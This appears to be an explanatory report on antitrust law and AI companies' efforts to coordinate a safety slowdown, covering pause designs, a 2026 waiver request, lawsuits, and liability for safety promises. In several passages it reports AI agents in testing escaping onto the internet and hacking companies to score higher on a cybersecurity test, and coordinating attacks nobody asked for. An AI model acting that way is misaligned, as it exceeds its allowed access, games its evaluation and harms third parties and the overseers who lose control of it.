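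The companies could also point out that the engineers' ban was unusually broad, covering simple projects as well as complicated ones. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by one colleague, would have decided the case on that ground and left open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition. A pause that began only when a model failed a test and ended once its developer fixed the problem would be far narrower. But Blackmun was writing about professions with a long tradition of regulating themselves, and the majority did not take his approach.

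A footnote in the majority opinion is more useful for ordinary safety work. In it, the Court noted that judges had upheld some restrictions on how companies market a product that protected the public and did not harm competition. An agreement to use a common test for biological risk might fit that description, but an agreement to stop training probably would not, because the companies would stop competing to build the better model while it lasted.

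### Four ways to organise a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out the most developed design for a joint pause. Evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models. Everyone withholds related research while the developers investigate, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

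Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, listed here from the loosest commitment to the tightest. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each under US law.

| Version | What the companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's model fails | Uncertain. The companies have some arguments for the rule of reason |
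| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High. A court could condemn the contract per se |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation obliges every developer to pause | None for obeying the law |

The antitrust risk rises as companies bind themselves more tightly, but it disappears when a statute requires the pause, because a company that stops to obey the law has not conspired with anybody. A statutory pause is therefore both the most binding kind and the legally safest, although companies cannot create one by themselves.

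Suppose that, under a mutual auditor, Alder's new model fails a test for help with biological weapons. The auditor tells Alder to stop, and Birch has to stop work on its similar model too, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Felstead sees this as the arrangement's main weakness, since one company's failure cuts another's output. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but separate contracts are a weak defence if each company signs only because the others are signing.

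The companies could lower their legal risk by dropping the promise to stop when a rival fails. Each would then be responsible only for its own models, as in product certification. Much of the safety benefit might remain, because if Birch's model has the same dangerous ability, it should fail the same test. But Birch would stop later, since it could continue until the auditor tested its model. A court could still object if the companies had agreed among themselves that a failed test must stop development.

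### Why a credible pause is easier to attack

In the payoff example, companies kept to a pause only if they were likely to catch each other cheating. They would therefore want inspections, a duty to report failed tests and a penalty for any company that secretly broke the pause. Felstead observes that these same measures would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

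The *NCAA* case shows how a judge might view agreements to slow down. The trial court called the association a "classic cartel", partly because it limited its members' production and had ways to punish members who broke the limits. A well-designed pause would also limit what companies produce and include ways to punish violators.

Verification can cause a further problem, because Alder may want to know about Birch's training schedule and unreleased models to check that Birch has stopped. Rivals can use that kind of information to coordinate on prices or release dates. An auditor can help by keeping the details confidential and telling Alder only whether Birch has complied. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) recommends similar protections, such as independent administrators and controls on who can see the data.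 Abbott is a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department.

This tension does not always arise. Proof of an agreement hurts the companies only if the agreement is unlawful, so inspections do no legal damage to a joint testing project that would survive the rule of reason. A company can also let outsiders verify its conduct without contracting with a rival, as Anthropic did when it decided to admit outside evaluators. If other companies did the same, each could decide for itself whether to slow down. That would be much easier to defend than a contract but less reliable, because any company could change its mind without breaking a promise to the others.

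### Why companies may avoid even lawful cooperation

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation short of a pause, such as joint testing or sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies may still avoid it because many parties can bring one. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute, the FTC can bring civil cases, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and customers can sue, often as a class action. A sympathetic federal official cannot promise that none of them will bring a case.

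Winning plaintiffs can also collect treble damages, or three times what they lost. An invented example shows what this does to a cautious company. Suppose that a joint testing project slightly delays some releases, and that lawyers see a 5% chance of a court finding it unlawful. If 10 million customers could each claim $12, the damages would be $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. The expected loss is:

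0.05 × $360 million = $18 million

A company that values the project at $15 million will turn it down, even though the project is 95% likely to be lawful. With ordinary damages, the expected loss would be only $6 million, and the company would go ahead. The company would also have to account for legal fees and several years of litigation. The project is probably worth far more than $15 million to society, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

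We can't easily tell how much cooperation this has prevented, because projects that lawyers stop early leave no public trace. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. It suggests that fear of regulators may be why they used only models that were already public, but competitors have other reasons to keep unreleased products from each other. Antitrust law did not prevent that exercise, nor did it stop the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, from agreeing in March 2025 to share safety information.

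### The 1969 case against the car makers

Time reported in 1969 that US officials had urged rival car makers to work together on devices to reduce air pollution. The Justice Department then sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this cooperation to hold back pollution control.

One of the devices fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer between $5 and $10. The government said the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also accused them of claiming that new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for their 1966 models, and of introducing the controls only after outside firms had developed similar ones. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

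Nobody proved the allegations in that case. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without charging anyone, and the companies settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (affirmed 1970). Several states, counties and cities tried to join the case to pursue treble damages. The judge refused, but he ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could seek it by subpoena. Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court for permission to bring their own case, according to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*. Because the government had not asked for damages, the companies' greatest financial risk came from other claimants.

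Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, the companies could not agree to delay installing pollution controls, but they could do lawful joint research on them and make agreements to which the Justice Department had consented in writing. A similar distinction between forbidden and permitted cooperation would suit AI fairly well.

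An AI pause would delay a dangerous product, which is morally very different from delaying a protection, as the car makers allegedly did. But AI companies could end up delaying protections too. Google DeepMind already says that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them. This is lawful as one company's policy. If several companies reached an understanding that none would install a costly safeguard until all of them did, they would be doing roughly what the government accused the car makers of doing.

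### What the law already allows

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review. The company describes the planned cooperation, and the department says whether it intends to sue or declines to answer. A favourable answer would be valuable, although it states only the department's present intention and does not prevent others from suing. Felstead, writing in 2025, saw no legal barrier to requesting a review, but no frontier AI company appeared to have done so. He suggests that companies may fear a non-committal answer that draws attention to their plans. That worry is reasonable, but a company that calls antitrust law the main obstacle to a pause has a stronger case if it has requested a review.

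The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must judge a contract for a qualifying research project under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the government, they can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example above, that limit would be enough to make the project worthwhile. The act covers testing and the exchange of research findings, so it would protect much of the safety work companies might do together.

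The National Cooperative Research and Production Act probably would not protect an agreement to pause, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a participant's products. The exclusion leaves such agreements exposed to the per se rule and treble damages, though it does not itself make them illegal. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

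Standard-setting bodies have similar protection under the act. AI companies could use one to agree on how to test for a dangerous capability and what counts as a failure, leaving each company to decide how to respond to the result. Felstead says a mutual auditor might qualify as such a body but leaves the question for further research. A standard that required every company to stop training would raise the same antitrust problem as a direct agreement to stop.

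Companies that want only to share warnings could benefit from a narrower exemption. Congress already lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law, and in 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill to do the same for information about severe risks from frontier models. Federal agencies could still obtain a court order against anticompetitive conduct. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks. Another, little-discussed route is the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

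Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing, research and standards, but only a law requiring every developer to stop would fully resolve the antitrust problem raised by a binding promise to do so.

US antitrust law generally allows rivals to lobby together for a law that would impose a pause. In the engineers' case, the government accepted that the society could still try to influence official action. So antitrust law cannot explain why a company would oppose such a law.

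### The federal inquiry and what antitrust experts advise

Federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in effect from 2000 until December 2024, included safety zones for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition. A project qualified if its participants together had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rival efforts remained outside it. Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped frontier AI companies. They fit a pause especially badly, because a pause works best when no serious rival remains outside it.

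The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and invited comments until 24 April. The topics they listed as examples included pricing algorithms, data sharing and joint licensing, but not AI safety, although several respondents raised it.

Abbott, one of them, asked the agencies to promise that they would not ordinarily challenge joint safety testing, technical standards or measures to prevent misuse of AI models. His proposed promise would not cover naked agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider joint project. So even a former FTC official who worries that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation would not automatically protect a pause.

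On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines. In November, the Chamber, which represents American businesses, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. Several suggested business reviews.

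The experts disagreed about what existing law can do. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another said the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. This disagreement matters more than their agreement about an exemption because, if the second expert is right, guidance can reassure companies about joint testing, where they can point to benefits for competition, but can do little for a pause justified only by safety.

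Some experts opposed an exemption out of distrust. One recalled that industries had often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation before release. That expert might welcome a slowdown if someone other than the companies decided how to carry it out.

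### How EU law differs

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. The difference is that companies can, in principle, defend any such agreement. They must show that it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

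AI companies could therefore defend a pause under EU law, which the US per se rule might not allow, but they could easily lose. They would have to persuade regulators that preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit of the required kind, and a pause covering every leading developer might eliminate too much competition. The EU's special exemption for joint research also fits poorly. One reason for it, according to the 2023 regulation quoted by Felstead, is that joint research can bring products to market more quickly, whereas a pause is meant to delay them. A pause among American companies that sell in Europe would have to satisfy both legal systems.

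## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver and the response to it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government to let rival AI companies discuss a joint slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive said his company would not wait for permission, the chairman of the FTC said he was suspicious, and four customers sued within six days. Before then, people who thought competition law would block a joint slowdown had to rely on legal opinion and on old cases about engineers and college football.

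### The employees' petition of July 2026

The public campaign began in July, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies circulated a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the end of the month, according to Axios. The obstacle Axios quotes from the petition is "intense competitive pressure", not competition law.

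The signers could point to an example from the same month. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This escape led OpenAI to pause training.

A petition was a legally safe way to ask for a slowdown, because US law generally lets rivals lobby the government together and an employee's signature does not bind the employer. But Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

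### What Amodei asked permission to do

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the petition and borrowed its name. He gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

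Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and the extra time would have been wasted. That reason has nothing to do with rivals or the law, so he would probably have seen no use for an antitrust exemption that year even if Congress had offered one.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

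Only the second step raised an antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations without legal problems. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that governments would only have to permit the conversations, not take part in them.

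Permission to talk might not have been enough. Suppose the government lets Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, discuss how fast they train their models, and they agree that neither will start a new training run for three months. If the waiver covers only the conversation, they could still be liable for the agreement, which is what the Sherman Act punishes. Amodei also wanted a joint limit on the rate of progress, which would have needed wider protection than the narrow waiver he described.

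### OpenAI's agreement and the talks already under way

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Constantin reports that Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centre capacity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

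Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. By his account, the three companies began working together before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver.

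Competition law evidently did not stop the companies from talking. How much this weakens the antitrust argument depends on what they discussed, which Lehane's remark leaves unclear. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI need not wait before "addressing AI safety". That could mean joint testing or shared warnings about dangerous behaviour, which companies could probably defend in court. It could also mean the speed of training, in which case OpenAI was taking the antitrust risk that Amodei wanted the government to remove.

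Amodei had never claimed that all cooperation needed a waiver, and by Lehane's account Anthropic was in the talks too. Presumably its lawyers thought some subjects were safe to discuss. The disclosure therefore weakens the broad excuse that rivals cannot discuss safety at all more than it weakens the narrower claim that they cannot agree to slow down.

Some critics of the waiver also thought safety talks could go ahead without it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure the talks until Washington provided better leadership.

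### The first replies from Washington

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September at a Georgetown University event. He said he was giving his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. He did not name Anthropic, but he said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public sign of how the administration viewed such an exemption.

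Ferguson was objecting to the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation can be expensive enough to keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption can let established companies compete less with each other. Anthropic had asked for both on the same day. Berkowitz reports that after Amodei's essay appeared, the company's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

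His argument would be weaker against a company that asked only for a law binding everyone, because under such a law it wouldn't need an exemption to slow down. His argument also doesn't show that the danger Amodei described is unreal. But companies hoping for a sympathetic regulator had learned that the head of one of the two federal antitrust agencies distrusted the request. His agency and the Justice Department were also preparing new guidance on cooperation between competitors.

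On the same day, two Republican senators attacked the idea of exempting AI companies at least as harshly, and the headline of Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, included the words "Are you freaking nuts". ABC News listed Trump's pushback, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and noted that the companies could, in theory, slow down at any time.

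### The exemption in the defence bill

A few senators had been working on a narrower exemption before Amodei wrote his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured it earlier in the year in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress regards as must-pass legislation. The exemption appears to be connected to a July proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Their bill would protect AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

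Even if a bill of this kind had passed, it would have done little to enable a slowdown. Alder could have told Birch that its newest model had learned to escape a test environment. But the exemption, as Mills describes it, covers only sharing information, so it would not have protected the two if they then agreed to stop training similar models.

The defence bill was apparently still open on 2 December, when Mowshowitz linked it to the three chip-control bills that Amodei supports.

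### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which they improve competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want a jury trial, treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The agreement could harm people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Subscribers can lose out even if the price never changes. For example, someone who pays $20 a month and gets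 a better model in December instead of October has spent $40 on two months of an older product.

Stan reports that the Buist plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails or witness from a secret meeting, which plaintiffs in cartel cases often look for. According to Stan, they say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance.

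The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he understood the legal risk, and that the companies' decision to go ahead without one shows they meant to coordinate anyway. They point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, which makes their case simpler. Under the per se rule, a good motive would not make the agreement legal. They have to show that Amodei and his rivals agreed to restrain competition and that this harmed customers, but not that he is wrong about the danger.

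Both points could be hard to prove. Altman agreed publicly with an opinion and promised to admit evaluators, but he did not name a training run that OpenAI would delay if Anthropic delayed one too. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar conduct by several companies isn't enough. Lehane's disclosure that some of the companies had been in direct contact helps the plaintiffs more than the endorsements do, but it shows only that those companies had an opportunity to agree.

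The public evidence is also uneven between the defendants. Lehane mentioned Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not SpaceXAI, and Musk's three-word endorsement contained no promise.

The waiver request could also support the opposite inference. People normally ask permission for things they have not yet done, so Anthropic may have been holding back from the riskier kind of coordination until it was lawful. This reading is harder to apply to OpenAI, which said it would not wait.

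METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in November as a year earlier, which makes it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that customers lost out. They could reply that the models would have improved even faster without an agreement, but a jury would then have to compare the real models with hypothetical ones.

No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December, so nobody yet knows whether a court will accept this way of proving an agreement. If the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents that could help either side, including records of the talks that Lehane disclosed.

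The lawsuit is good evidence for one part of the companies' argument. Felstead had written in Lawfare in March that both real and perceived antitrust uncertainty discourages AI companies from working together on safety. A company considering a joint slowdown now knows that customers sued four AI companies within a week after executives publicly discussed one. But almost anyone can file a lawsuit, and this one is weak evidence of whether a court would condemn a real agreement to slow down.

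The lawsuit may also discourage companies from being open. Amodei explained publicly what he wanted to do and why he thought it needed permission, and the plaintiffs now cite this against him. A cautious lawyer might advise the next executive to say less, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a safety agreement from an ordinary cartel.

### The administration's position in October

The White House accord that company leaders signed later in September gave Amodei part of what he wanted. He said it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that slowed down in keeping with its spirit could not tell a court that the law required the slowdown. Official encouragement offers less protection than a legal duty. In 1969 the government sued the car makers over cooperation that officials had urged.

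In October the administration rejected the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects an established company from competitors. The administration was therefore willing to support outside checks on each company, but not to let the companies slow down together.

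Law360 describes a much wider request than the one in Amodei's essay. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" from antitrust liability that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The proposals discussed in 2026 differed mainly in how much they would permit.

| Proposal | What it would permit | Would it protect an agreement to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Schiff's bill, July | Sharing information about threats | No |
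| Amodei's narrow waiver, September | Certain safety conversations between rivals | Probably not, if it covered only the conversations |
| The broad exemption described by Law360, October | A coordinated slowdown of development | Yes |

An official could reasonably support the first and reject the third. A broad exemption would let the companies decide together how quickly to improve their products, and the public would have to trust them to use that power only for safety. A narrow waiver carries less of this risk but is less useful to anyone trying to arrange a pause.

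By approaching regulators, the companies partly answered an earlier criticism that they blamed antitrust law without asking the authorities for help. But they requested a general exemption rather than submitting a specific plan for a business review, in which the Justice Department would have had to consider particular tests, time limits and conditions for resuming work.

Regulators' support would not have fully protected the companies, since the Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if Ferguson had welcomed the idea. Only Congress could have granted an exemption that also covered private lawsuits.

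A US exemption would also have left the companies open to antitrust challenge in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. As of 12 September, nobody had asked the Commission for clearance. The companies would have had to decide for themselves whether a slowdown met the EU's conditions and defend that judgement if challenged.

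### What the companies did without a waiver

OpenAI and Anthropic kept arguing for a slower pace after the lawsuit, but both put more weight on public rules. On 21 September, three days after the suit was filed, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards, according to Mills. This may not have been a reaction to the suit, since Altman had already welcomed federal standards.

Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November shows a similar change in emphasis. In September his second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law made that difficult. In November he described it as governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI". He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The five do not include an antitrust waiver,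 which companies would hardly need if Congress imposed the limits itself.

In the meantime, Anthropic acted alone, taking measures that required neither a waiver nor a rival's consent. These included embedded evaluators, a pretraining delay and a 14-day wait before using a new model in research.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic imposed on itself. Antitrust law does not prevent Anthropic from waiting 90 days on its own. If the company would accept the longer wait once its rivals had to observe it too, fear of falling behind them is the more likely explanation for the difference. However, Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may have wanted to start with a shorter one.

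## How a fixed safety promise creates legal exposure

A company that makes a safety promise on its own faces little antitrust risk, but making the promise public exposes it to other laws. If it breaks the promise, regulators can accuse it of deceiving customers, injured people can use the promise as evidence of carelessness, and investors can claim that it misled them. California can also fine a large AI company for failing to follow its own published safety framework.

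These risks give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will". The table sets out the main claims they have to consider under US law.

| Claim | What the person suing must prove | Who can sue | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under section 5 of the FTC Act | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | The FTC | Usually an order to stop, with heavy fines if the company later breaks the order |
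| Deception under California's Unfair Competition Law | The company's conduct was likely to deceive the public | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and customers who lost money or property | A court order and repayment, plus up to $2,500 per violation in government cases |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm | The people harmed | Compensation, and occasionally punitive damages |
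| Securities fraud | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and they relied on it and lost money as a result | Investors who bought or sold shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, without proving reliance or loss | Compensation for investors, or fines for the government |
| False statement in a share-offering document | The document contained an important false or misleading statement. Investors need not prove that the company intended it | Investors who can trace their shares to the offering | Compensation based on the fall in the share price |
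| Breach of California's SB 53 | A large developer did not follow its published framework, or made a materially misleading statement about it | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Promises to customers

The FTC does not have to show that a company meant to deceive. Under a 1983 policy, it presumes that express claims and safety claims matter to customers. An AI company could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of the company's policy on biological weapons, but it would have to overcome that presumption.

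Even a voluntary promise can create legal exposure. Snapchat told users that the photos they sent would disappear, but the FTC alleged that recipients could easily save them. Snapchat settled in 2014 without paying a fine but had to accept twenty years of outside monitoring of its privacy programme. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. A company may therefore pay little in fines for its first broken promise but a great deal for the next.

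Deception law leaves companies fairly free to change their safety commitments. If Alder, the invented AI company from the earlier examples, announces that it will drop a safeguard next month, its future customers can take that into account. Alder faces much more legal risk if it drops the safeguard and leaves the old promise on its website.

The FTC is investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, and reportedly plans to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the investigation began in the summer and that an FTC spokesperson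 confirmed the subpoenas.

The FTC can subpoena a company without accusing it of wrongdoing. But it requested both marketing materials and incident records, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Axios reported later in October that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

California has gone further and sued OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

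Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state still has to prove its allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

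At up to $2,500 per violation, OpenAI's total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum for each defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted one misleading message to each of a million Californians. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated by counting misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. Bonta is also asking OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

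OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California gives the state another way to enforce the company's commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed the binding agreement with Bonta when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

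Vague language has not protected OpenAI from lawsuits either. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026 under a state law that allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the assurances Florida disputes include a statement on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission" and an advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT.

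Florida will probably find the advertisement easier to use, because a judge can check whether a protection was always on. Courts often dismiss broad statements of values as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable customer treats as fact. Hedging may therefore help a company win a case even if it doesn't prevent the lawsuit.

### Promises as evidence of carelessness

Suppose someone uses an AI model to make a poison and the victims sue the developer. The victims have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, and the developer's own policy is an obvious source of evidence. If the developer had written that such a model needed a filter but released it without one, a jury might conclude that the developer knew the filter was necessary.

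US courts usually let juries see a company's policies but do not treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat the store's employee manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does and that judges should not discourage this by turning its best practice into a legal minimum.

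This offers AI companies only limited reassurance. A jury can judge how Wal-Mart dealt with a wet floor without consulting its manual, because jurors know roughly what a careful shop would do. But few people know how a careful developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, and there are few statutes or settled industry practices to go by. A jury might therefore give the developer's own policy considerable weight.

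A promise can occasionally give a company a new legal duty. A company that takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, at least if carelessness would increase the danger or if people have relied on the protection. A claim that the company failed to do so is called negligent undertaking. For example, Alder might tell a DNA supplier that its software screens every order for dangerous sequences. If the supplier stops its own checks and Alder then turns off the screening without telling the supplier, people harmed by a dangerous order could have a strong claim.

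Members of the public would find it harder to show they relied on a long safety policy that few of them had read. A negligent undertaking claim also generally covers physical harm, not disappointment or lost money. Plaintiffs are nevertheless bringing such claims against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes negligent undertaking alongside claims of defective design and failure to warn, and names Altman personally as a defendant.

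In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy broke promises that some people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who accepted a job because of such a promise might sue under promissory estoppel, which sometimes lets a court enforce a promise without a contract. They would have to show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable. Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

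### Promises to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a document describing its business and the risks to it. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over an important false statement in that document without showing that the company meant to deceive them, so a careless sentence about safety can cost the company a lot of money even if its author believed it.

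Before Anthropic's public filing, The State of AI commented that if the company described AI risk as its own staff do, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a written concession that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it played down the risk, its employees' public statements could contradict it. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. During the same period, Anthropic pointed to its model testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy as safeguards.

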